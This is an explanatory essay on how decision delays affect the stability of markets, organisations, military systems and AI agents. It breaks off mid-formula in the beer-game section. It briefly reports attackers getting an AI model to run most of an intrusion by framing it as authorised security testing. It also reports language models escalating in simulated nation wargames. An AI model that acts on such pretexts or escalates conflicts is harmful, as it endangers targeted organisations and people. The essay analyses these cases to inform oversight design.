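# Decision delays and system stability: what happens when automated agents act without waiting

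## Delay, feedback and stability

A decision delay is the time between an event and the response of a person, organisation or machine. A trader needs a fraction of a second to see a price and press a key. A bank's credit committee may need a month to decide on a loan, and a parliament may need several years to pass a law. Computers have removed many of these delays. This happened early in financial markets, where programs have traded at high speed since the 1990s. In office work, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) now edit files, send messages and buy things. Writers disagree about whether markets, organisations and states remain as stable when their parts act without waiting.

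People who think about institutions tend to praise slowness. Legislatures read a bill more than once, consumer law often gives buyers a few days to cancel, and stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. The same idea now appears in advice on AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can review them, and ask developers to build in "strategic points of friction" that help users keep thinking critically.

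Engineers treat delay between measurement and correction in a control system as a hazard, because a correction that was right when the measurement was taken may be wrong by the time it takes effect. For example, someone who turns a shower tap, feels no change and turns it further may be scalded when the hot water arrives. In *Are large complex economic systems unstable?*, the physicist Sitabhra Sinha (2010) points out that delay makes prices oscillate, but that markets also appear to have become more volatile as trading sped up.

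Some of this disagreement is probably about words. "Delay" and "stable" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true for one pair of meanings can be false for another.

### Corrective and amplifying loops

Feedback occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that this cycle can either dampen or amplify the system's behaviour.

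A corrective loop, which engineers call negative feedback, pushes a system back towards its target. A thermostat does this by turning the heating on when the room cools below the set temperature and off again once the room has warmed. An amplifying loop, or positive feedback, pushes a system further in the direction it is already moving. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hiss, the amplifier makes the hiss louder, and the microphone picks up the louder hiss, until the sound becomes a howl. Despite their names, either kind of feedback can be good or bad. Savings that earn compound interest grow through an amplifying loop, and a thermostat with the wrong setting keeps a room uncomfortable through a corrective one.

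Markets contain both negative and positive feedback. A shortage raises the price, and the higher price draws in more supply until the shortage ends. Sinha describes this textbook mechanism as negative feedback. But a falling price can also frighten holders into selling, which lowers the price further.

Gain is how strongly a loop responds to a given deviation. Suppose a heating controller takes a fresh reading at every step and corrects a fraction g of the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. The gap at the next step is then (1 − g) times the current one. With g = 0.5, an error of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then to 1. With g = 1.5, the controller overshoots and the error runs 4, −2, 1, −0.5, so the temperature swings but settles. With g = 2.5, the error runs 4, −6, 9 and keeps growing. The controller always corrects in the right direction, but above g = 2 it responds too strongly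 to settle. A delay in the readings lowers that limit.

Gain can also rise because many agents move together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes shopping agents that all buy from the cheapest seller. When that seller raises its price, the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too, and the cycle repeats. Raising a price in response to high demand is an ordinary correction, but here the gain is very high because a small price difference moves all demand at once.

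Latency is the time between an event and an agent's response to it. Its effect depends on the type of feedback loop, because it slows the spread of trouble in an amplifying loop but delays the remedy in a corrective one. A proposal to "slow things down" is therefore hard to assess unless it is clear which loop would be slowed.

### What a delay may contain

Deliberation delay is the time in which people gather information, object and revise before they act. When a committee takes a month to decide, that month may include dead time, smoothing, a hold, or a mixture of these.

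A system responds only after the dead time has passed, so it acts on old information. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a regulator that watches aggregate statistics, deliberates, and punishes agents only after a set delay, by which time they have changed their behaviour. If the delay exceeds a critical length, the outdated punishment causes oscillations or runaway instability.

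Smoothing is the delay that comes from averaging several readings before acting. A central bank that waits for three months of inflation figures before changing interest rates deliberately acts late so that it reacts less to a single odd month. Similarly, in *Delayed Repression*, regulated agents that react at once to each lull in enforcement exploit it and set off oscillations, while those that learn from the cumulative record of punishment resist this pattern.

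A hold is a pause in which orders or proposals collect before any of them takes effect. Sealed bids for a building contract work this way. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) mentions proposals to do the same with trades, processing them in batches at slower intervals so that the fastest programs lose some of their advantage. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives an administrative version, in which an automated system's decisions go out only after someone has reviewed the batch.

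A made-up example shows how differently dead time, averaging and a hold affect an agent's response. A signal stands at zero until a false rumour sends it to 10 for one minute. An agent with three minutes of dead time responds at full strength, three minutes late, when the signal has already returned to zero. An agent that averages the last four readings responds at a strength of 2.5 for four minutes. Under a four-minute hold, the response waits in a queue, and the sender can withdraw it before it takes effect if the rules allow. If the signal instead jumps to 10 and stays there, all three arrangements reach the full response in the fourth minute, so measuring that time alone would not distinguish them.

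Writers who praise deliberation mostly seem to be thinking of smoothing and holds, and of the new facts and objections that turn up during the wait. The engineer's warning about delay applies most directly to dead time, but smoothing and holds also have drawbacks. An average of old readings is partly out of date, and a hold delays urgent corrections as well as foolish ones.

### What "stable" may mean

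In its basic sense, stability is a system's tendency to return to its previous state after a disturbance. Sinha takes this sense from ecology, where researchers measure stability by how quickly small disturbances to species' populations die away.

Stability is a property of the whole system and cannot be inferred from the parts alone. Sinha illustrates this with a market of N traders, each of whom, left alone, drifts back to being equally likely to buy or sell. A fraction C of the possible pairs influence each other, with random strengths that have mean zero and variance σ². The market returns to balance only while NCσ² is below 1. With 100 traders and a tenth of the pairs linked, the limit is a σ of about 0.32, measured on a scale where each trader's own pull towards balance is 1. Past that limit, a small disturbance grows even though each trader would be steady alone. The model contains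 no delay, so delay is only one of several sources of instability.

In a second sense, a system is stable if its swings do not grow. This is a weaker condition than returning to the starting point, because a price that cycles forever between the same high and low meets it without ever settling. Control engineers care a great deal about whether swings fade, persist or grow.

Traders and journalists usually use "stability" to mean low everyday volatility, where prices move little in an ordinary minute or day. Regulators care more about whether extreme events are rare. A record of calm days provides little evidence about extreme events, because by definition it contains few of them.

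High-frequency trading can reduce everyday volatility while making crashes worse. High-frequency trading firms use programs that trade within milliseconds or less and hold positions briefly. According to a review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, these programs regularly reduce short-term volatility because they tend to trade against temporary price errors. They also react similarly to the same public information, so their actions are more closely correlated than those of human traders. The review reports that they amplified, but did not cause, the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse in American share prices. Whether the programs appear to steady the market may therefore depend on whether one measures ordinary minutes or crashes, even in the same data. The review is a narrative review of selected studies, so it is better evidence that the two measures can give different results than of how often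 they do.

### In the loop and on the loop

When a person supervises a machine, where the delay occurs depends on what the machine does if the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, whereas a system with a human on the loop acts immediately and a person can intervene.

Baum and Laux describe this as the difference between a gate and a switch. At a gate, the process produces no decision without the person, while at a switch the person can prevent, change or override a decision that would otherwise go through. They place the dividing line between two adjacent levels of a well-known scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this step is one more increase in machine authority,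 but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has, because silence stops the action at the lower level and allows it at the next. The veto window is an odd kind of delay, since it makes the computer wait without requiring anyone to use that time.

A gate, which requires a person's approval before the machine acts, limits the whole system to human speed. A switch, which lets a person stop the machine, leaves it running at its own speed, so an error can spread until the person reacts. Sometimes no one can react in time. A self-driving car finishes emergency braking before its passenger could object, so a person can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

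In practice, designers mix the two. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of specifications for agents that work in repeated cycles and found that 36 per cent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, touched live systems, or reached the outside world.

### How long responses take

The latencies in this dispute run from millionths of a second to years, and the sources measure different things. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives the shortest possible gap between a price message going out and an order coming back on Eurex, its derivatives exchange. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, uses messages from a stock exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, to time the races in which firms compete to act on the same price change.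 *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, by Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), measured how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The task involves no choice, so it gives a floor for human response. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* reports how many tokens (words or pieces of words) two leading language models produce each second, and dividing 500 by that rate gives the time for a 500-token reply. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) offers only a broad range for how long people take to make a decision. Committees and legislatures vary too much for a typical figure, so the last two rows are single cases.

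| Response | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible reaction to a price message on Eurex | 2.8 microseconds | Deutsche Börse |
| Most common length of a race between trading firms | 5–10 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| A person pressing a button at a signal | 0.21 seconds, after correction for equipment delay | Woods and colleagues |
| A language model writing 500 tokens | 9–10 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
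| A person making a decision, such as an approval | minutes to days | *Beyond the Sum* |
| Periodic review of an automated system's logs | a day to a week | Baum and Laux |
| Gap between scheduled meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee | six to seven weeks on average | eight meetings a year |
| The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | over three years | April 2021 to August 2024 |

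At the top of the table, the exchange's own equipment limits how fast firms can react. In the most active products, around ten firms react within 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the minimum possible time. The fastest can start to send an order while the price message is still arriving, and divert it to a discard address if the rest of the message makes the order unwanted. People cannot supervise individual trades at this speed. Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025) records a peak of 201,000 requests a second across its trading system. At that rate, about 43,000 requests would arrive in the time an average person takes to press a button.

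*Beyond the Sum* describes AI agents as responding in milliseconds, which fits trading programs much better than agents built on large language models. The nine seconds spent writing is about three million times the minimum reaction time on Eurex, and the model must also process its prompt before the first word appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that for two of OpenAI's models this wait grew more than proportionally as prompts got longer. Such an agent is slower than a human reflex but much faster than most human judgement. A supervisor can often see what it is doing, but may fall behind when it asks for one approval after another.

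### Three views of delay

One view is that delay stabilises a system, because time to gather facts, hear objections and calm down stops many errors and panics before they take effect. Another is that delay destabilises it, because corrections based on old information overshoot, and that a faster corrective loop would keep the system steadier. A third is that stability depends on relative speed, so a system stays stable when its corrections keep pace with the disturbances they have to contain, whether that takes microseconds or months.

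## The view that deliberation delays stabilise

A classic statement of this view appears in *The Federalist*, a series of essays published in 1787 and 1788 to support ratifying the US Constitution. Numbers 62 and 63, which most historians attribute to James Madison, defend the Senate as a steadier second chamber. Number 63 argues that the public, moved by passion or a clever falsehood, sometimes demands measures it will later regret, and that a calmer body should then hold them back "until reason, justice, and truth can regain their authority over the public mind". Madison writes that Athens had no such body, and that its people could sentence a citizen to drink hemlock one day and vote him a statue the next.

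Madison's evidence is his claim that every long-lived republic had a senate. He counts three such republics: Sparta, Rome and Carthage. Three cases are weak evidence that senates make republics last, particularly without a count of the republics that had a senate and fell anyway.

He and later writers give at least five reasons why a wait might steady a system. It may average out noise, let passions cool, give opponents time to object, stagger responses, and preserve differences of opinion. These reasons are largely independent, and some of the effects can be achieved without a wait.

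### Averaging out noise

Suppose a system should sit at zero, and x(t) is its actual position at step t. An official measures the position with an error n(t) and corrects a fraction a of the reading, so a is the gain:

x(t+1) = x(t) − a(x(t) + n(t))

The errors are independent of each other, with mean zero and variance σ². Collecting terms gives x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) − a·n(t). After the system has run for a while, its variance V stays the same from one step to the next, so V = (1 − a)²V + a²σ². Solving for V gives

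V = aσ² / (2 − a)

The system is much steadier when the official reacts weakly to each reading. With full correction (a = 1), the variance is σ², because the official passes every measurement error on to the system. With a = 0.2, it is 0.11σ².

This version of the model overstates the benefit of a weak response because only the official disturbs the system, which would make a = 0 the best choice. If a real shock with variance τ² also hits the system at every step, the variance becomes (a²σ² + τ²) / (a(2 − a)). Full correction then gives σ² + τ², and a = 0.2 gives 0.11σ² + 2.78τ². The weak response is better only if the measurement noise has more than twice the variance of the real shocks. The argument from noise therefore applies better to a central bank reading monthly statistics than to a fire brigade.

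A more basic objection is that nobody in this model waits. The official with a = 0.2 acts at every step, and the system is steady because each action is small. Waiting makes it slightly less steady. With no outside shocks, basing each correction on the reading from one step earlier raises the variance at a = 0.2 from 0.11σ² to 0.14σ². A program that made equally small corrections without waiting would get the whole benefit.

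Defenders of deliberation can reply that institutions usually respond weakly because they wait. Few officials set an explicit gain, such as 0.2, but their procedures can have a similar effect. They average three months of figures, which cuts the variance of independent errors to a third. They bargain, which tends to make bold proposals more modest. They also require several bodies to agree, so most passing alarms lead to no action. This description of institutions seems right, but it makes the benefit depend on what people do during the wait. A committee that meets once a quarter and then acts in full on the latest figure delays its response without weakening it. Averaging also fails to remove an error that lasts as long as the wait, such as a rumour that everyone believes throughout a month-long wait.

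### Cooling, objecting and taking turns

The mechanism Madison describes in Federalist 63 delays action on a demand for a law so that the feeling behind it can fade. This works only if the feeling fades before the delay ends and nothing renews it. Experiments on cooling-off periods test whether people do calm down, and advocates of delay often cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which leaders did.

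Federalist 63 also contains a warning about slowness. Madison accepts that people spread over a large territory catch violent passions from each other less easily than a crowd in a small district, but he adds that the same distance may leave them under the influence of a falsehood for longer. Distance slows both the amplifying loop that spreads the passion and the corrective loop that would expose the falsehood.

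During a delay, people can cool down on their own, but an objection has to come from someone who learns of the plan, finds the flaw and reaches a person with the power to change it. US federal agencies, for example, usually publish a proposed rule and invite public comments before they adopt it. Federalist 62 relies more on each chamber's power to refuse than on time. Because both chambers must agree, anyone plotting to seize power has to win over two bodies instead of one. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) combines both elements in its suggestions for military AI, which include mandatory human review at key escalation thresholds and structured delays for particularly risky decisions. A delay that is secret, or in which objectors have no power, would add little besides dead time.

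Staggering works differently, by letting each agent respond to the effect of the previous agent's action. For example, ten heating controllers share a room, and each corrects a quarter of the gap it reads, whether they act together or in turn. If all ten read the thermometer and act at the same time, their combined gain is 2.5, which is above the limit of 2, so the error keeps growing. If each waits to read the thermometer until the previous correction has taken effect, every turn leaves three quarters of the gap, and ten turns shrink an error of 4 degrees to about 0.2.

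The benefit comes from differences between the controllers' delays. If all ten waited exactly an hour, they would collide an hour later. A uniform pause may even synchronise agents that would otherwise act at different times. This is one worry about circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a large price move.

Human institutions stagger their responses partly by accident, because some people read the news late and some committees meet only on certain days, and partly by design. The US Constitution puts a third of the Senate up for election every two years. Federalist 62 criticises state elections for replacing half the representatives each time. Copies of one program that receive the same signal lack the accidental delays, but a designer can stagger their responses deliberately. On early Ethernet networks, when two computers transmitted at once and garbled each other's messages,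 each waited a random time before trying again. These waits lasted tiny fractions of a second, so responses can be staggered without slowing them to human speed.

### Slow learners and varied opinion

The best-known formal argument that slowness preserves useful disagreement is March's (1991) model of organisational learning. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* distinguishes exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement of what an organisation already does. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience tend to drift towards it and may stop searching too early.

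1. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with the value 1 or −1.
2. Each of 50 members holds a belief about every fact: 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The model assigns these beliefs at random.
3. The organisation has a "code", meaning its accepted beliefs as embodied in rules and procedures. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
4. In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p1. March calls this socialisation.
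5. In the same period, the code learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. Let k be the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code on a fact, minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code keeps its old belief with probability (1 − p2)^k and otherwise adopts theirs. With p2 = 0.5 and k = 3, it changes its mind with a probability of 87.5 per cent.
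6. The process continues until the code and all the members agree on everything. March ran 80 simulations for each setting.

Faster learning produces agreement sooner, but when members adopt the code quickly, the beliefs they agree on are less accurate on average. Beliefs are most accurate when members learn slowly from the code and the code adapts quickly to them.

The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it. If the code holds a false belief for five periods, a member with p1 = 0.1 who started with the true belief has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of still holding it. For a member with p1 = 0.9, the chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Fast learners usually give up their correct beliefs before the code can learn from them.

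March also divided the members into fast learners (p1 = 0.9) and slow learners (p1 = 0.1). At the same average speed, this mixture reached more accurate beliefs than a uniform group. Before the group reached agreement, the slow learners contributed most of the gain from variety, but the fast learners' own knowledge benefited most. Members therefore have no obvious personal incentive to learn slowly. This may be the best argument for imposing slowness by rule, since individuals who choose their own speed will probably learn too fast for the good of the group.

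In another version, the facts change. Each has a 2 per cent chance of flipping per period. If the membership is fixed, the code's accuracy rises at first and then falls to the level of chance, because once everyone agrees, no one is left to learn from. If each member has a 10 per cent chance per period of being replaced by an untrained recruit, the code stays moderately accurate. The recruits know less than the people they replace, but their beliefs are more varied. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, also finds that a little turnover offsets the harm from rapid socialisation.

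In March's model, agreement is stable at every learning speed when the facts are fixed, and slower learning makes it more accurate. When the facts change, the organisation fails because its beliefs are too stable. The result therefore does not prove that slow organisations are more stable. It also does not support slow decisions at the top, because the organisational code does best by learning fast when members learn slowly. The model also assumes that the organisation can tell which members know more than it does, which real organisations often cannot do.

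In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (working paper 2005, published 2007), Lazer and Friedman removed the central code and made the network between agents the source of delay. Their simulated agents look for good solutions to the same problem, and the less successful copy the more successful. On a complex problem, a series of small improvements can lead to a solution that no further small change improves, even though a much better one exists. If information travels fast, all the agents soon copy the best early solution and the search narrows. A slower network lets more agents keep working on different approaches. Efficient networks and fast-moving information therefore gave better results in the short run and worse ones in the long run.

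This adds a time horizon to March's argument. The same slow network hurts a group that needs an answer soon but helps one that can keep searching, so a general recommendation to slow communication is incomplete unless it states how long the group has to decide.

Experiments with people give mixed support. For *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer gave groups of 16 people a complex problem and varied who was connected to whom. People in dense clusters found more varied information but came up with less varied theories. Shore and colleagues attribute the narrower range of theories to people knowing each other's ideas and so interpreting the information alike. This fits the idea that close contact reduces variety, though the experiment varied connections, not delays. For *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 web-based experiments,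 also with groups of 16, and found that efficient networks outperformed inefficient ones even on a problem that should have favoured slow communication. The simulations show that slowness can preserve useful variety, but whether it does so in real groups probably depends on how readily people copy each other, which the models fix in advance.

### Slack and inertia

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a structural reason to value delay. Perrow classified technical systems by whether their parts interact in unexpected ways and by how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and there are few spare supplies or people. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can delay a step when something fails. A university can postpone an exam when the heating fails, but the fuel in a nuclear reactor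 keeps giving off heat after shutdown, whether or not the operators understand the alarms.

Perrow expects serious accidents sooner or later in systems that combine unexpected interactions with tight coupling, however careful the staff, so he calls these accidents "normal". *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) applies the idea to military AI. These systems have inner workings that are hard to observe, and they may respond to threats too fast for people to supervise them in real time.

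Slack lets people wait without making them wait every time. If a factory keeps a stock of parts between two machines, the second can keep running while mechanics repair the first, and on a normal day the stock delays no one's decision. Perrow's argument therefore supports designs that let people stop a process safely more than it supports rules that always slow the process down. He reasons largely from case studies, notably the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Such cases show how a fault spreads through a system without slack, but not how often tightly coupled systems run without trouble.

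Michael Hannan and John Freeman argue in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection favours organisations that are slow to change. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. An organisation achieves this by repeating the same routines, which also make it hard to change. Reorganising threatens its survival because it disrupts working routines and exposes an old organisation to some of the risks of a new one.

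This would explain why slow institutions are common even if nobody chose slowness for its benefits. But in this account inertia is a by-product of reliability, so making an organisation slower would not necessarily make it more reliable. Hannan and Freeman also define inertia relative to how fast the environment changes, so an organisation that counts as flexible in one industry may be inert in another.

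### Flash wars and strategic latency

Many recent arguments for delay come from writers on military AI. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, popularised the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems start or escalate before political leaders can step in. The term and much of the reasoning for delay are modelled on the "flash crash".

White (2026), the deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, describes step by step how automated systems could start a conflict. A sensor glitch or a planted false signal leads one side's AI to predict an attack with high confidence. The prediction passes a preset threshold and triggers a pre-emptive action, which sets off the other side's automated response. Within seconds, both sides are in a conflict that their leaders do not yet know about. A human decision at any point in this amplifying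 loop would slow the escalation.

White's main evidence that such a loop can run out of control is the Flash Crash of 2010, which he blames on competing high-frequency trading programs. Tsvetkova and colleagues blame the programs only for making the crash worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also compares markets with military AI, but accepts that the definitive cause of the crash has not been established. The analogy is also weak because two hostile states have no common operator who could stop them, whereas an exchange can halt all trading on its own market. Buyers can also bid a fallen price back up, but nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. If flash wars are possible, these differences make them more dangerous than flash crashes, but they also make it hard to estimate the likelihood of a flash war from market data.

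Part of the case rests on military risks rather than markets. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, describes how a state that expects a fast opponent to destroy its nuclear forces before it can respond may automate more of its launch process, raise its alert level or give field commanders more authority. Each of these steps shortens the state's own deliberation delay and would probably make its opponent more afraid. The paper also points out that automation could make nuclear communications harder to disrupt, which might relieve some of the pressure to act early. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that automatic retaliation can turn an accident into a war, and mentions suggestions that MonsterMind, a US cyber-defence programme, could one day launch counter-attacks without human involvement.

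Direct evidence on these scenarios is scarce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that human constraints used to limit escalation and that AI removes them, and cites experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024). According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, these experiments put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models showed some form of escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

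That evidence concerns the models' choices, not their speed. The simulated nations acted in turns, so a month's pause between turns would have left the same models with the same decisions. The experiments support bringing in someone with different judgement. A delay allows time for this but does not ensure that it happens. The models are also at least two years old.

Policy institutes are cautious about the evidence. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thinks that pressure to react faster may increase the risk of miscalculation, but says the effect of military AI on nuclear escalation has been studied relatively little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds only "nascent evidence, at best", and suggests that the perceived dangers could instead make decision-makers more careful about where they use algorithms. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making*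 (2026), a commentary from Singapore, suggests that even if people remain formally in control, stability may depend on warnings arriving slowly enough for people to understand them.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* makes a broader argument, beyond the military setting, about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It argues that AI may make technology and society change very rapidly. People need time to notice problems, prepare for them and choose a response, so events could become too fast for meaningful human involvement, and a future that people do not keep steering is likely to be bad for them. AI Impacts illustrates this with a car's stopping distance. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking begins, however good the brakes are.

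This argument uses no market data or experiments, so its strength depends on its premises. AI Impacts lists several doubts about them. For instance, it is unclear whether deliberate steering has played a large part in civilisation's survival. AI will also probably make it faster to detect dangers and respond to them, which would shorten the equivalent of the driver's 1.5 seconds.

One proposed remedy is for a military to deliberately build delays into its command process to protect human judgement. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, calls these delays "strategic latency". His 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes such a mechanism without using the phrase. Before a high-stakes action, the system must wait for authorisation, and it aborts if none arrives within a limited time. The check sits outside the AI model, so an enemy cannot bypass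 it by deceiving the model. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as moving a sensor, need no authorisation.

Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed, because an opponent who did not do the same would gain an advantage. He therefore holds a narrow version of the view, in which most of the system runs fast and people must approve only the few actions that no one can undo.

Unlike most writers on flash war, Oktenli starts from a recent case. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers had got its model to carry out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations by presenting the work as authorised security testing. People were involved at only a few points. The case is good evidence that software can act faster than people can review its actions, but it does not test the hold, because attackers who control a system have no reason to install one. Oktenli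 also warns that many steps that are each harmless can add up to serious harm, so a reviewer who sees only the next action may approve every part of an attack.

Aborting by default is safe only where doing nothing is safe. In missile defence, a hold that ended in an abort would let the missile through. White would require near-certainty before a machine acts in an unclear crisis but would accept less in fast defensive operations. Varying the required certainty changes how readily the system responds without adding a delay.

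## The view that delay destabilises and speed helps

Delay can do damage even without an urgent threat such as an incoming missile. Control engineers use a short equation to calculate how much delay a corrective loop can tolerate before outdated corrections destabilise it.

### The delay equation

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its target at time t. A corrective loop pushes the system back at a rate proportional to that distance, but it works from a reading that is τ hours old:

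x′(t) = −k x(t − τ)

Here x′(t) is the rate at which the distance changes, and k is the gain. Without a delay, the distance shrinks smoothly to zero for any positive k. A delay τ makes the outcome depend on the product kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives three ranges. If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), a system that starts from a steady displacement returns without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), it overshoots, but the swings fade. Above π/2, the swings grow.

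Both thresholds come from trying the solution x = e^(λt), which turns the equation into λ = −k e^(−λτ). A swing that neither grows nor fades has λ = iω, where ω is its angular frequency in radians per hour. This requires cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k sin(ωτ). The shortest delay that satisfies both has ωτ = π/2 and ω = k, so kτ = π/2. A return without swings requires a real, negative λ. Writing λ = −r gives kτ = rτ e^(−rτ), which is at most 1/e, so kτ cannot exceed 1/e.

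Suppose a reservoir has stood 10 centimetres above its target for some time. An operator now adjusts the gates so that the level changes each hour by half the gap shown on the gauge (k = 0.5 per hour). The gauge reading may be half an hour, two hours or four hours old.

| Age of the reading | kτ | What the level does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 0.25 | Falls steadily, and is 0.6 cm above the target after 4 hours |
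| 2 hours | 1 | Falls to 5 cm below the target after 4 hours, rises to 2.4 cm above it after 8.7 hours, then settles |
| 4 hours | 2 | Falls to 15 cm below the target after 6 hours, rises to 21 cm above it after 13.6 hours, and keeps swinging more widely |

In the four-hour case, the level reaches the target after two hours. But the gauge shows 10 centimetres until hour four, so the operator keeps draining at the full rate. The gauge does not reach zero until hour six, when the reservoir is already 15 centimetres too low. The operator then refills it too late, because each adjustment is the right one for the level four hours earlier.

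The half-hour delay does no harm here. Without it, the level would be 1.4 centimetres above the target after four hours, which is further away than with the delay. The slightly old reading shows a larger gap, so the operator drains a little harder.

The equation describes pure dead time, and other kinds of delay are less dangerous. In *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, Bernard and Crauste (2014) proved that if a system is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable with any spread of delays that has the same average. For example, the operator might respond to a running average that gives older readings progressively less weight. If the average age of the readings is T, the equation becomes that of a damped spring, x″ + x′/T + kx/T = 0, and its swings always fade. With T at four hours, the reservoir falls to 6.8 centimetres below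 its target, rises to 2.1 centimetres above it and settles, whereas four hours of dead time made it unstable. However, averaging makes the level start to overshoot at a lower value of kT. Haskovec gives the limit for a return without swings as 1/4, instead of 1/e.

### Late economic policy

Markets can produce the same swings without an operator. Sinha describes producers who learn late that demand has risen and then need time to make more. The price climbs while supply is still low. By the time the extra goods arrive, the high price has reduced demand, so the price falls steeply. Producers then cut back, again too late, and the cycle repeats.

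Governments that try to smooth such cycles face the same problem. Milton Friedman analysed it in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability* (1953). Let X be what national income would be without the policy, and Y the amount that the policy adds or removes. If the two have standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and correlation r, the variance of actual income is

σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2rσ_Xσ_Y

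The policy steadies income only if r, the correlation between the policy's effects and the fluctuations it is meant to offset, is below −σ_Y/(2σ_X), where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the policy's effects and σ_X is that of the fluctuations. If the two standard deviations are equal, r must be below −0.5. A policy whose effects are uncorrelated with the fluctuations makes income less stable.

If a full-strength policy exactly mirrors a regular cycle but runs late by a fraction f of the cycle's length, then r = −cos(2πf), and the policy stops helping once f reaches one sixth. According to *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015), the 33 US business cycles between 1854 and 2009 lasted 56 months on average, and a sixth of that is about nine months. A half-strength policy could run almost a year late before it did harm. This is only an illustration, because the actual cycles lasted anywhere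 from 17 to 128 months, and a government does not know in advance how long the current one will last.

Friedman came to favour steady growth of the money supply over attempts to offset each boom and slump. He did not conclude that governments should act faster. In a 1948 article he had divided the lag into the time needed to recognise a problem, the time needed to act on it, and the time before the action has an effect, and a faster committee shortens only the first two.

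The New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an electrical engineer, applied control theory to the same problem. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), he compared policies that respond to the present gap in output, the total of past gaps, or how fast the gap is changing. Responding to past gaps removes a lasting shortfall but tends to set off cycles. Responding to the rate of change damps those cycles because the government starts to ease off before the gap has closed. In a 1957 paper, Phillips varied the form of the lags and found that a policy that stabilised one version of his model could destabilise another. This is a serious problem in practice because nobody knows the lags in a real economy very precisely.

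### The beer game

The best-known experiment on delayed correction is the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students about feedback. Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a 1989 article in *Management Science*, analysed how people played it.

Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and places an order with the next player up the chain, except the factory, which orders its own production. Orders and shipments take time, so beer arrives several weeks after a player orders it. Holding a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a customer a case costs a dollar a week. The players may not discuss strategy. Each player bets a dollar, and the team with the lowest costs wins the pot.

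Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The players do not know this in advance, and only the retailer sees customers' orders.

The teams' costs averaged $2,028, compared with Sterman's benchmark of $204, the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule achieved in computer simulations with the same information. Customers' orders rose by four cases a week, but the increase grew as it passed up the chain, and orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Stocks ran out, then piled up far beyond what anyone needed. Sterman used only 11 of 48 games because the players' records in the rest contained too many errors. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the true average cost was probably higher.

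To find the cause, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − stock − β × beer on order)

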